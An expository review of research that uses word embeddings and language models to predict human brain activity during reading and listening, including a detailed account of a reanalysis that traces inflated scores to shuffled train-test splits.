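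The pictures are a bigger problem, because a vector built from verbs can predict a response to shape. Vegetables look more like each other than like vehicles, and they also appear near "eat" in text. Some of the best-predicted voxels were in the occipital cortex, which processes vision. But the learned weights for "eat" identified a region that other researchers link to taste, and those for "push" identified a region linked to planning movements, which we wouldn't expect if the vectors predicted only visual responses. None of the 115 random word sets scored above 0.68, so the choice of verbs mattered. The experiment included no abstract nouns, so it didn't test whether "eat" and "push" would help much in predicting the response to a word like "justice".

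### Two hours of stories

*Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex* (Huth, de Heer and colleagues, 2016) used spoken stories instead of pictures and single words. Seven people, including two of the paper's authors, were scanned while they listened to ten stories from *The Moth*, a little over two hours in all. For the test, each person heard an eleventh, ten-minute story twice, and the researchers averaged the two brain recordings.

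Each word vector in this study has 985 numbers, one for each word on a Wikipedia list of basic English words. The researchers searched 604 books, 2.4 million Wikipedia pages and 36 million Reddit comments, counting how often each word from the stories appeared within 15 words of each basic word. They took logarithms of the counts and standardised them, partly to correct for some words being more common than others. In the resulting vectors, "month" and "week" correlate at 0.74, and "month" and "tall" at −0.22.

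Huth and colleagues then fitted a separate ridge regression to every voxel of every listener, entering each feature at four time delays. Besides the 985 semantic features, the regression included 41 features for the number of words and speech sounds per scan and the identity of the sounds. These accounted for responses to speech regardless of its meaning, and their weights were discarded after fitting. On the new story, the predictions correlated with the recorded responses across much of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex. The researchers map the correlations voxel by voxel, on a colour scale that runs up to 0.6.

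The researchers then ran a principal components analysis, which looks for the few directions along which the 985 weights per voxel vary most. It found about four dimensions that the listeners shared. The main one runs from words about people, emotions and violence to words about touch, places, numbers and appearance. The researchers also grouped the best-fitting words into twelve clusters, labelled them by hand ("social", "tactile", "numeric" and so on), and coloured each voxel by the kind of word that drove its response. The resulting semantic maps made the study famous. An atlas fitted to all seven listeners has 77 semantic areas in the left hemisphere and 63 in the right.

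The maps looked much alike across the seven listeners, but all of them had grown up and gone to school in Western industrial societies. The maps were also nearly symmetric between the hemispheres, which is odd because studies of brain damage point to the left side for word meaning. Huth and colleagues left Broca's area, a classic language region in the left frontal lobe, out of the atlas because the semantic features did not predict its responses clearly better than simple speech features did. Many of the areas they kept belong to the default mode network, which is active during introspection and daydreaming, rather than to the language network that many later studies focus on.

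### What word co-occurrence could not settle

Both experiments established that the contexts in which a word appears in text carry some information that is also present in brain activity, even though nobody told the model what a word such as "celery" means.

The information could be coarse, however, with only four shared dimensions. A commentary in Discover magazine on the 2016 study pointed out that the method might tell "child" from "yellow" but would struggle with "son" and "daughter". A clinical score, by contrast, depends on differences between neighbouring words in one person's description of one picture, where most of the words are about the same few things.

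Several other properties of words correlate with meaning. Frequency is perhaps the least worrying, because both teams rescaled their vectors to reduce its influence, although neither included it in the regression as a competing predictor. Concreteness is harder to rule out, because one end of the main dimension in the story study has words for things that people can see, touch or count. A voxel that responds to concrete words of any kind would show up there.

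Topic is the hardest confound to separate from word meaning. Word vectors built from a 15-word window capture what a passage is about more than what a particular word means, so "nurse" and "hospital" get similar vectors though they aren't synonyms. Stories also stay on one topic for a while. During half a minute about a funeral, the words are social and emotional, and the listener also pictures the church, feels sad and wonders what the widow is thinking. The regression can't separate a voxel's response to the words from its response to these other processes. Huth and colleagues added predictors for emotional and physiological factors and found that they made no difference to the semantic weights, which helps rule out the listener's emotions as an explanation but not mental imagery.

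### Adding the words that came before

Static vectors also represent each word in a story independently of the words around it. In 2018 Jain and Huth, in *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI*, tried to fix this with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes one word at a time and carries forward information about earlier words. They trained it to predict the next word in 20 million words of Reddit comments. Each of its three layers had 985 units, so its vectors were the same length as the static ones, and the brain-prediction model had the same number of weights to fit with either kind.

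The recordings came from six people who had heard the same eleven *Moth* stories. For each word, Jain and Huth extracted vectors from each layer after the network had read between 0 and 19 preceding words, which made 60 versions to compare with the static baseline. To score a version, they squared the correlation in each voxel on the held-out story (keeping its sign), summed the squares over all voxels, and averaged the totals of the six listeners. Nearly every version beat the baseline. The second layer with a long context did best, and the gains from adding context levelled off after 10 to 15 words.

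Some of that gain did not come from context. The first layer was well ahead of the baseline with no preceding words, so the network had learned a better static vector. It also stayed ahead when Jain and Huth gave it random words as context.

Context mattered for the other layers. With random context, most versions scored below the static baseline. In a subtler test, the researchers gave each word the context of another occurrence of the same word, so that the vector for "dog" in "this is my dog" might come from "I saw the dog". Scores fell again. This shows that the right context helps, but the borrowed context came from a different place in the stories, so the swap removed both the topic of the passage and the meaning of the sentence, and either loss could explain the drop.

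Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, extended this work to transformers. They used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, shown one word every half second for 45 minutes. They tested four models: BERT, Transformer-XL (a transformer built for long texts), ELMo (based on LSTMs) and the Universal Sentence Encoder, which produces sentence embeddings. For each, they compared a vector for the latest word with a vector for the latest ten words.

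Toneva and Wehbe tested their predictions differently from Jain and Huth. Each participant read the chapter only once, so there were no repeated scans to average, and a single scan is very noisy. They therefore compared 40 seconds of real recording with two stretches of predicted recording, one from the right moment and one from a random moment, and checked which was closer. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Single-word vectors mostly predicted activity in temporal areas that respond to isolated words as well as to connected text. The ten-word vectors from BERT, Transformer-XL and ELMo predicted activity in most of these areas and in parts of the areas that respond only to connected text. The sentence encoder did much worse in both groups of areas, possibly because it builds its vectors by averaging.

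This is better evidence for the role of context than a higher total score would be, because the extra prediction appeared where earlier experiments had led researchers to expect it. The middle layers did best once the context exceeded 15 words. This pattern has held up well enough that the 2025 review by López-Cardona and colleagues has "intermediate-layer advantage" in its title.

Two further results make it harder to tell what the embeddings contributed. Three other people had read the chapter during magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields fast enough to follow single words. From about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared, ELMo's single-word vector and the number of letters in the word predicted some of the same activity over the visual cortex. Around 200 milliseconds, the vector and the word's part of speech also predicted some of the same activity. The first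 overlap is unsurprising because ELMo builds its vectors from letters, but clinicians would not count either letters or part of speech as semantics.

Toneva and Wehbe also replaced BERT's learned attention, which weights some words more than others, with a plain average over the words, one layer at a time. In the first six layers, this improved the brain predictions for contexts of up to 25 words, and the altered models did better than the original on 8 of 13 grammar tests. They took this as a sign that brain data could help improve language models.

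They also warned against ranking different networks by their brain scores, because each network may organise the same information differently. A 2021 comparison of 43 models ranked them this way and got far more attention.

### How large the gain looks now

Scoring by matched pairs, summed squares or matched stretches makes it hard to compare one study's gain with another's. Fodor (2025), in *How well do language models describe the brain?*, therefore ran six fMRI datasets, with 74 participants in total, through the same analysis. The material ranged from single written sentences to audio stories and the *Harry Potter* chapter. Neighbouring scans are similar, which can inflate the scores, so Fodor cut the stories into sentences and estimated the response to each one before fitting any encoding model. He also ran RSA on the same data.

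Every model correlated positively with every dataset, by both methods. Language models usually beat static vectors, but Fodor calls the advantage "modest and somewhat inconsistent across datasets". A preprint of the comparison, *How Large Language Models Align with the Brain*, adds that the difference was unrelated to a model's size or complexity, and suggests that earlier, larger differences may have come from choices of method. The evidence on size conflicts, since *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) reports that much larger models predicted responses about 15 percent better in three listeners.

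Cutting stories into sentences probably puts contextual embeddings at a disadvantage, because their strength is supposed to be carrying information across longer stretches of text, so the true gain may be somewhat larger than Fodor's. The RSA result deserves more attention than the ranking, though, because RSA involves no reweighting, and a positive correlation there is therefore closer to what a clinical score needs than any regression result.

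In *fMRI Encoding and Decoding with LLMs*, Liu and Kobayashi (2026) compared static and contextual vectors from the same models. The static vectors are input embeddings, which a transformer looks up before its first layer. The contextual vectors are hidden states from a later layer. In the more reliable voxels of three listeners, input embeddings gave correlations of 0.32 to 0.44 and hidden states 0.16 to 0.45. Hidden states did better than input embeddings for the BERT family but worse for the LLaMA models. For the smallest GPT-2, the correlation dropped sharply, from around 0.41 with input embeddings to around 0.17 with hidden states.

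The static vectors did strikingly well, but the set-up favoured them. The researchers used only each model's last layer, although middle layers usually predict best, and gave each model only the words inside a single two-second scan, about six. They also trained and tested on the same story, using different repetitions, so the test included no new words. When they replaced ridge regression with a more flexible network, nearly all the models and both kinds of vector scored between 0.40 and 0.45. The flexible network had probably learned the time course of that one story, whichever vectors it received.

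Fodor's comparison is the better guide. In it, contextual embeddings keep a small average advantage, and the evidence for that advantage is still clearest in the areas that respond only to connected text. A clinician may have good reasons to score a transcript with BERT rather than word2vec, but these brain studies give only weak support for that choice.

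## The 43-model comparison of 2021 and its reanalysis

Experiments up to 2019 showed that embeddings predict some of the brain's response to language. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, based mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. They reported that the best embeddings predict nearly all of the response, after allowing for noise, and that GPT2-XL did best overall. Models that were good at predicting the next word of a text also tended to be good at predicting brain activity. The team took this as strong evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

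The 2021 study became the most cited of its kind, and several later ones copied its methods. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They found that a set of numbers containing no language did as well as GPT2-XL under the original test, and that the main results did not hold under a stricter one. Idan Blank, a co-author of the reanalysis, was also the second author of the 2021 paper.

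### The models, the recordings and the scores

The 43 models were three static embeddings (including GloVe and word2vec), two recurrent networks (the general type Jain and Huth used), and 38 transformers, most of them related to BERT or GPT-2. The recordings came from three earlier experiments, and the team kept only the voxels or electrodes that a localizer had selected.

Each dataset is named after the study that produced it and the year. In Pereira2018, ten people read passages of three or four sentences in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. Each passage covered a single subject, such as beekeeping. Each sentence appeared for four seconds, followed by a four-second gap. Nine people read one set of 384 sentences, six read another set of 243, and five of them read both. Everyone read the material three times, and the researchers averaged the three responses to each sentence.

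In Fedorenko2016, five people with ECoG electrodes read 52 unrelated sentences of eight words each, one word at a time. The data come from 97 electrodes, 47 of them in one person. In Blank2014, five people listened to eight stories of about five minutes each during fMRI. The researchers averaged the voxels within each of twelve language regions per person, which gave 60 time courses in total.

For each sentence, word or two-second stretch of story, the team fed the model the text so far and kept the last token's vector from each layer. For each layer, they fitted an ordinary regression, without the ridge penalty, on 80 percent of the recordings and correlated its predictions with the other 20 percent. They repeated this with a different 20 percent held out each time until they had tested all the recordings. They then divided the correlation by the noise ceiling and reported each model's best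 layer.

| Dataset | Recording | People | Material | Noise ceiling | GPT2-XL's share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | fMRI | 10 | 627 written sentences in passages | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| Fedorenko2016 | ECoG | 5 | 52 separate written sentences | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| Blank2014 | fMRI | 5 | 8 spoken stories | 0.20 | 32% |

The claim of nearly 100 percent therefore rests on two of the three datasets, and their ceilings are low. A correlation of 0.32 corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in a voxel's recording, and 0.17 to about 3 percent. On the stories, GPT2-XL's raw correlation works out at roughly 0.06, or less than half a percent of the variation. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledged the low ceilings and contrasted them with 0.82 for single-cell recordings from the monkey visual system. They suggested that GPT2-XL fell short on the stories because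 following a story takes a longer context.

### What the ranking seemed to show

Transformers generally predicted brain responses better than recurrent networks, and both did better than static embeddings. The ranking also looked stable across datasets. Models' scores on the two sets of passages correlated at 0.94, and scores on the passages correlated with those on the separate sentences (0.50) and the stories (0.63). Schrimpf and colleagues argued that the results were therefore not a quirk of any single dataset.

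The next-word prediction score came from a simple readout trained on top of each model and tested on Wikipedia articles. A model scored well if it gave a high probability to the words that came next. Across the models, this score correlated with the brain score at 0.44, averaged over the datasets, although the correlation for the ECoG sentences alone was not significant. Scores on other language tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and how similar two sentences are, didn't correlate with brain scores. Judging similarity is close to what a clinical program does with a transcript, so even in the original analysis, a high brain score was not evidence that a model judges similarity well.

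The team also tested the models against the reading times of about 180 people who read stories one word at a time. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted these times better, with a correlation of 0.67. Hadidi and colleagues did not re-examine the reading times, so their reanalysis does not challenge that result.

Surprisingly, even untrained models partly predicted the brain responses. An untrained transformer has the same layers as a trained one, but its weights are random, so it has learned nothing about language. The team still fitted a regression from its vectors to the brain data, as they did for trained models. Untrained GPT2-XL scored about 51 percent of the ceiling, averaged over the three datasets. Training improved the typical model's score by about half, but it made some models worse on the ECoG sentences and the stories. The team also tested a random vector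 for each word, as long as GPT2-XL's but with no transformer to mix in the context, and this scored below 15 percent.

Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the transformer's design contributes to how well a model predicts brain responses. They speculated that human cortex might also start out with a structure that makes language easy to learn. Hadidi and colleagues cite a later paper that goes further, proposing to treat the brain's language system as an untrained network whose output feeds a trainable one.

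### How neighbouring scans leak into the test

Brain recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading, which is called temporal autocorrelation. In fMRI, one cause is that the blood response is slow, so the response to one sentence overlaps with the response to the next. Alertness also rises and falls over minutes, and a reader may still be thinking about the previous sentence.

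This is a problem because Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits instead of testing on a different stretch of the recording. When a fifth of the sentences are held out at random, a held-out sentence from a four-sentence passage has a more than 99% chance of having at least one other sentence from that passage in the training data. A regression can then do well without any link between language and the brain, by identifying which passage a sentence comes from and predicting roughly the voxel's response during the rest of that passage.

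GPT2-XL makes this easy because it processes each sentence together with the earlier ones in the passage, which gives sentences from the same passage similar vectors. The 2021 analysis probably strengthened this effect by mistake, because it also fed the model sentences from other passages on the same topic.

Contiguous splits hold out whole passages, sentences or stories, so the test recordings have no close neighbours in the training data and the regression has to generalise to new text.

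### A control without any language

To measure how much shuffled train-test splits inflate prediction scores, Hadidi and colleagues built a control, the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model (OASM). Its features encode only which recordings were made close together in time.

In a made-up example, a person reads two passages of three sentences each, one about bees and one about gloves. Each sentence has its own column in the table. A sentence's row has a 1 in that column and 0.5 in the columns of the sentences just before and after it in the same passage. (The real analysis spreads the 1 with a bell-shaped filter.) The last column gives one voxel's response relative to its average. The voxel is more active during the bee passage, perhaps because the reader was more awake.

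| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Voxel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bees 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | held out |
| Bees 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gloves 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −3 |
| Gloves 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | held out |
| Gloves 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −3 |

A shuffled split might hold out the middle sentence of each passage. The smallest weights that fit the other four rows are 2 for each of the first three columns and −2 for each of the last three. The prediction is then 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 for "Bees 2" and −4 for "Gloves 2". Both predictions have the correct sign, although the features contain no words.

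Holding out the whole glove passage instead leaves only zeros in the last three columns of the training rows, so the regression keeps those weights at zero and predicts zero for every glove sentence. OASM therefore cannot predict anything under contiguous splits, and any score it gets under shuffled splits comes from neighbouring sentences in the training data.

On the real recordings with shuffled splits, OASM did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets, and GPT2-XL never significantly beat it. The outcome was the same when Hadidi and colleagues tried three ways of turning GPT2-XL's token vectors into one vector per recording, and when they repeated everything with a ridge penalty.

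Equal scores don't prove that two models predict the same part of the signal, so the researchers also fitted both together. The share of GPT2-XL's predictivity that the control accounts for is

share = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(control)) / R²(GPT2-XL)

where R² is the fraction of the variance in the held-out recordings that a model explains. If GPT2-XL alone explained 10 percent, OASM alone 12 percent and the two together 14 percent, then GPT2-XL would add 2 points to the control. That is a fifth of its own 10, so OASM would account for 80 percent.

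The actual share was over 80 percent for the passages, over 50 percent for the ECoG sentences and nearly 100 percent for the stories. An earlier preprint from the same group, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), had reported similar results, with 81.5 and 62.7 percent in the two passage experiments. On the stories, its version of OASM explained about 104 times as much variance as GPT2-XL.

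Some of what OASM predicts may be a real response to content rather than error, though, because sentences from the same passage share a subject, and nobody can separate the two in these recordings. Adding GPT2-XL to OASM also significantly improved predictions in about 20 percent of the voxels and 30 percent of the electrodes. But if passage labels can match a model's score, we can learn very little from that score about how the model represents language.

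Schrimpf and colleagues had checked their scores with a form of RSA and got similar results, but this doesn't rule out the leak. Sentences from the same passage are likely to be alike both in GPT2-XL's vectors and in the scans, and RSA counts that as agreement.

### Holding out whole passages

When Hadidi and colleagues switched to contiguous splits, GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed above zero. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) give an idea of the size of the drop in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*. Using the original kind of regression on the Pereira2018 passages, they got a correlation of about 0.35 when they held out random sentences and about 0.10 when they held out whole passages. The 0.35 is above the supposed ceiling of 0.32, and with that ceiling, 0.10 would be about a third of the explainable correlation.

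The drop wasn't uniform, so it affected the comparisons between layers and models. For the passages, GPT2-XL's early and late layers did best under shuffled splits, while its middle layers did best under contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, scores under the two kinds of split correlated at −0.60 to −0.86, depending on the token pooling method. The pattern also reversed on the stories under two of the three pooling methods, but stayed broadly similar on the ECoG sentences. Studies that used shuffled splits to pick the best layer therefore probably picked the wrong one. The contiguous result agrees with the advantage for middle layers that Toneva and Wehbe had found.

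The link with next-word prediction also disappeared. Hadidi and colleagues used 36 of the original models and the original prediction scores. With contiguous splits, next-word prediction correlated significantly with brain score only when they included the static embeddings, which do poorly on both measures. Among the 34 contextual models, the correlation was not significant on any dataset with any pooling method. Only one of their analyses within a single class of model was significant. Scores also stopped being consistent across datasets. Without the static embeddings, a model's score on one dataset predicted its score on another in only one of nine comparisons.

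Researchers can get a single vector for a sentence by taking the last token's vector, or by averaging or summing the vectors of all the tokens. Schrimpf and colleagues took the last token, which in the passages is always a full stop. This suits GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, but BERT processes it in both directions, so there is no particular reason for the sentence's meaning to be concentrated in the full stop's vector.

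Hadidi and colleagues compared each left-to-right transformer with each BERT-like one on the passages. With last-token vectors, 51.1 percent of the comparisons significantly favoured the left-to-right model, even under contiguous splits. With averaged or summed vectors, fewer than 10 percent did. The 2021 paper had described GPT-2 as perhaps the most cognitively plausible transformer because, like people, it can't see upcoming words. GPT-2's high ranking, which had made this idea attractive, seems to have come mostly from the choice of split and token. Newer recurrent networks did about as well as transformers.

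One part of the original ranking held up in the reanalysis, where static embeddings still scored below every contextual model on all three datasets. Fodor's comparison, described earlier, also found a small advantage for context, so the advantage is probably real, but neither result shows what contextual models have that static ones lack.

### Position, word rate and static vectors

One possible answer is that a contextual vector carries information about where a word or sentence stands in the text, and a static vector doesn't. Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a small set of features called PWR, for position and word rate. For the passages, PWR records whether a sentence comes first, second, third or fourth, and how many words it has. For the ECoG sentences, it records the position of each word from one to eight. For the stories, it has a ramp that rises at the start of each story and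 then levels off, plus the number of words in each stretch of text. Unlike OASM, these features are defined the same way for every passage or story, so they can predict recordings for one that wasn't used to fit the regression.

With contiguous splits, PWR did as well as static embeddings on the passages, about as well as the contextual models on the ECoG sentences, and better than the contextual models on the stories. The researchers then asked how much of GPT2-XL's predictivity these simple features could account for. They added GloVe vectors only for the passages, because GloVe did not improve on PWR in the other two datasets.

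| | Passages | ECoG sentences | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled splits: share OASM accounts for | over 80% | over 50% | nearly 100% |
| Shuffled splits: where GPT2-XL adds to OASM | about 20% of voxels | about 30% of electrodes | no regions |
| Contiguous splits: share PWR accounts for (with GloVe for the passages) | over 85% | over 80% | nearly 100% |
| Contiguous splits: where GPT2-XL adds to those features | 3.4% of voxels | 4.7% of electrodes | no regions |

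The figures in the last two rows were similar for three other models, including a recent Llama model and a newer recurrent network.

The stories column is the least informative. In the preprint, GPT2-XL predicted none of the 60 regions better than chance after correction for multiple tests. Its performance was so close to zero that dividing by it makes the share unstable, as Hadidi and colleagues point out, and there was almost nothing for PWR to account for.

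For the passages, the raw figures in the preprint are more informative. In the larger experiment, GPT2-XL explained 3.2 percent of the variance, compared with 2.5 percent for position, sentence length and static word vectors together. In the smaller one, it explained 3.7 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for those simpler features. In the published analysis, GPT2-XL significantly outperformed PWR plus GloVe on the passages with two of the three pooling methods, so contextual embeddings do seem to add a little predictive power.

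GloVe is the part of this baseline closest to word meaning. PWR alone accounted for about 55 percent of what GloVe predicted in the passages, and adding GloVe to PWR made a significant difference in only 7.6 percent of the voxels. GloVe does add something, but much of the prediction that looks like meaning overlaps with a sentence's position and length. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that the dataset is poorly suited to finding out which features of language let embeddings predict the brain. Showing that embeddings do so because they carry meaning will require other recordings.

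### Why untrained networks scored well

PWR also explains the result for untrained models. On all three datasets it accounted for more than 98 percent of what untrained GPT2-XL predicted. The untrained network added nothing significant in any voxel, electrode or region.

An untrained GPT-2 encodes position because it adds a vector to each token according to the token's place in the text. These vectors are random before training, but each place gets the same vector in every passage. The opening sentences of all passages therefore share a set of position vectors, and their representations are similar when the researchers sum over the tokens in each sentence.

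Sentence length affects the sum of a layer's outputs over the words in a sentence because of a function that each layer applies to its numbers. The function leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The inputs are random and average about zero, so the outputs average a bit more than zero. If the average is 0.3 per word, the sum is about 2.1 for a seven-word sentence and 5.4 for an eighteen-word sentence, so it is roughly proportional to the number of words.

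Feghhi and colleagues use these two routes to explain the scores under contiguous splits. The original analysis used shuffled splits, which probably gave untrained networks another advantage. Schrimpf and colleagues had guessed that an untrained transformer produces something like a smoothed average of the words over a stretch of text. If so, neighbouring sentences would get similar vectors, which would raise scores under shuffled splits. This would also fit the poor score of the random word vectors, which had no context to smooth over.

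Hadidi and colleagues' explanation leaves little reason to think that the transformer's design is brain-like, because measuring length and position in the text would give the same information.

### Arguments in defence of the original results

The best case for shuffled splits comes from Kauf and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the 2021 paper. Their article came out shortly before the preprint and is mainly about which features of a sentence matter for prediction, but it ends with a careful discussion of splits. They point out that when whole passages are held out, the regression may have to predict responses to sentences about a topic, such as beekeeping, that was absent from its training data. A drop in the score could reflect that difficulty as well as the loss of leaked information.

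To narrow down the causes, they gave GPT2-XL each sentence without the rest of its passage. The score under shuffled splits fell from 0.35 to 0.26, still far above the 0.10 when whole passages were held out, so they tentatively ruled out shared context in the embeddings as the main cause of the high scores. That left autocorrelation in the scans and unfamiliar topics as possible causes. To separate these, they suggested recording people who read sentences on varied topics in random order, so that sentences on the same topic are no longer read one after another.

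Hadidi and colleagues answer that Pereira2018 already allows a fairer test. The passages in each experiment cover 24 topics, with three or four passages on each. They held out at most one passage per topic at a time, so the training data always included others on the same topic. GPT2-XL's score still fell, and the layer pattern still reversed. Unfamiliar topics may therefore explain part of the drop, but are unlikely to explain most of it. One of Kauf and colleagues' own results supports this conclusion. In one version of their test, even lists of random words predicted the brain's responses to real sentences fairly well with shuffled splits, but not when whole passages were held out.

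Another objection is that controlling for position may remove real effects of meaning. The researchers who first recorded the ECoG data found that activity in many electrodes climbs from word to word through a sentence, and they interpreted this as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. If they are right, a feature that counts from one to eight partly tracks this process, and removing its contribution also removes some of what embeddings are supposed to capture. The passages raise a similar doubt, because those in one of the two experiments present their information in a consistent order. Hadidi and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the brain is responding to position, to content that varies with position, or to both.

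This point weakens the claim that GPT2-XL's success on these datasets is spurious, but it doesn't restore the original conclusion. If a count from one to eight predicts most of what GPT2-XL's 1,600 numbers predict, the data can't show that the model and the brain build meaning in the same way. The stories give less reason for doubt. Their signal is near the start, and an earlier study of much longer recordings, *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, had already dropped the first 100 seconds of its test material because of a similar effect.

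The datasets are also small, which may count against large models. The passages contain only 627 sentences and the ECoG recordings cover 416 words, but the regression has to fit 1,600 weights for each layer of GPT2-XL, compared with a handful for PWR. With more weights, the regression can more easily fit noise in the recordings. The researchers tried to compensate by using a separate penalty for each set of features and by choosing the best settings for their controls from as many options as GPT2-XL has layers. These precautions are sensible, but they can't make up for a shortage of data.

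The figures of 3.4 and 4.7 percent count only the places where GPT2-XL's contribution was large enough to reach significance in a single noisy voxel or electrode, so a smaller contribution could be present elsewhere. The test also treats neighbouring errors as independent, which makes significant results slightly too likely, but the researchers got similar results with a version that corrects for this.

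Members of the original team acknowledge a separate mistake in the code repository for *The neural architecture of language*. They fed GPT2-XL and the other models all the sentences on a topic in a fixed order, while participants read the passages in random order. They report that correcting this barely changes the scores across models. The note doesn't cover shuffled splits, so it doesn't affect the main criticism.

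Hadidi and colleagues caution that they examined only the language network, on three datasets, and that the stories contain unusually complex sentences. They identified eight studies that used shuffled splits. Seven of these used the same recordings, and only Kauf and colleagues had clearly reported the shuffling. Of 28 studies on other recordings, one used shuffled splits. The reanalysis therefore removes the field's most quoted number, the 100 percent, but leaves most of the other evidence untouched. Some of that evidence comes from people who listened to many hours of stories, which provides enough data to show what a large model can add.

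## Next-word prediction and the claim of a shared mechanism

Engineers trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word of a text, and one possible explanation for its match with brain activity is that the brain does the same. If so, embeddings would resemble something that listeners compute, which would strengthen the case for using them to study patients. Across 43 models, skill at predicting the next word correlated with brain scores, which seemed to support this explanation, but the correlation was no longer significant among contextual models when Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages. Other evidence comes from electrodes, which are fast enough to record brain activity just before a word begins.

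### Recording the brain before a word begins

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) analysed ECoG recordings from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute story from the radio programme *This American Life* without being asked to predict anything.

The team first checked how predictable the story was. They had 300 online volunteers, in six groups of 50, guess every word in one segment of the story per group. On average, 28 percent of the guesses were right, compared with 6 percent for always guessing "the". For about 600 of the 5,113 words, more than 70 percent of the volunteers guessed correctly. The share of volunteers who guessed a word correctly correlated with the probability GPT-2 gave that word at 0.79 when the model had at least 100 words of context, and at 0.46 when it had two.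 People can therefore anticipate many words when asked to. The team could then use the patients' recordings to test whether people also do this when they are just listening.

For each word, the researchers measured high-gamma activity at 161 moments, from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after. They fitted a separate encoding model for each electrode at each moment. For example, the model for half a second before onset uses the vector for "monkey" to predict what the electrode recorded half a second before the storyteller said "monkey". If the model can predict this activity for words outside its training data, the activity must contain some information about the coming word.

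GPT-2's vectors are a poor choice for this test, because they also contain information about the preceding words and could predict the brain's response to those. So the team started with GloVe's static vectors. At 160 electrodes on the left side of the brain, the predictions were most accurate 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began. They were already above chance about 800 milliseconds before the word began, when the storyteller was about two words away from saying it.

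Goldstein and colleagues ran several controls because neighbouring words might be related in ways that produce this result without any anticipation. They replaced GloVe with arbitrary vectors of 50 random numbers, which identify a word but contain no information about its meaning or its usual neighbours. These vectors also predicted activity before onset, and still did after the team removed pairs of words that occurred more than once in the story. The vectors of the previous word and the coming word together also predicted early activity better than the previous word's vector alone.

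One striking test used words that GPT-2 got wrong. After "our story begins deep in the", GPT-2's most probable word is "ocean", but the storyteller said "rainforest". Before such a word began, the vector of GPT-2's wrong guess predicted brain activity better than the vector of the actual word. After the word began, the actual word's vector did better. Using the volunteers' wrong guesses instead of GPT-2's gave similar results. This suggests that the listeners' brains were predicting a specific word before they heard the actual one.

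Activity after a word began also rose with the word's surprisal, most strongly about 400 milliseconds after onset. Surprisal is the usual measure of how unexpected a word is, and it equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the word. GPT-2 gave "monkeys" a probability of 0.82 at one point in the story, a surprisal of 0.2, while a word with a probability of 0.01 would have a surprisal of 4.6.

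The team then switched to GPT-2's contextual vectors, which significantly predicted activity at 208 electrodes on the left side, including 71 that GloVe had missed. The advantage over GloVe disappeared when the researchers averaged all of a word's vectors into one. Predictions also got substantially worse when they swapped vectors between different occurrences of the same word, so that "monkey" in one sentence got the vector for "monkey" in another.

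Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain and GPT-2 share three computational principles. Both predict the next word before it arrives, compare the prediction with the actual word, and represent words according to their context. They added that the brain probably implements these principles differently, since a transformer processes many words in parallel while people hear them one at a time.

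The gain from contextual vectors may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers tested each encoding model on a random tenth of the words. Most test words therefore had neighbours in the training set, and neighbouring words have similar GPT-2 vectors because they share most of their context. The significance test preserved the autocorrelation of the recordings, so GPT-2 probably does predict them better than chance, but part of its lead over GloVe could come from this leakage. Swapping vectors between sentences doesn't settle this, because it also moves each vector to a different part of the story.

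### How neighbouring words can imitate anticipation

A regression can use a word's vector to predict brain activity from before the word is heard, even if the listener isn't anticipating that word, because words in a text are related to the words before them. In a Sherlock Holmes story, the word before "Holmes" is often "Sherlock". An electrode that responds only to the current word will respond to "Sherlock", and the regression can link that response to the vector for "Holmes".

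Suppose each word is represented by a single number, the numbers of neighbouring words correlate at 0.3, and the brain's response to a word correlates at 0.5 with that word's number. The response will then correlate at 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 with the next word's number, even though the listener hasn't heard that word yet.

In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026), Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues first repeated the pre-onset analysis on magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes. GPT-2, GloVe and arbitrary vectors all predicted brain activity before a word began. GloVe vectors predicted this activity better for words that GPT-2 had correctly predicted, by 17, 25 and 46 percent in the three listeners, although the differences in correlation were only 0.004 to 0.011. In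 a second dataset, with 27 listeners and much less speech per person, vectors again predicted activity before a word began, but they were not reliably better for predictable words.

The researchers then replaced the brain data with two systems that can't anticipate anything, which they call passive control systems. The first was the sequence of word vectors itself, where they used each word's vector to predict the vectors of the words before it. The second was the sound of the speech, which they summarised for each word as nine numbers: the energy in eight frequency bands and the overall loudness. If the sound before "Holmes" can be predicted from the vector for "Holmes", the reason can only be that certain words tend to occur together.

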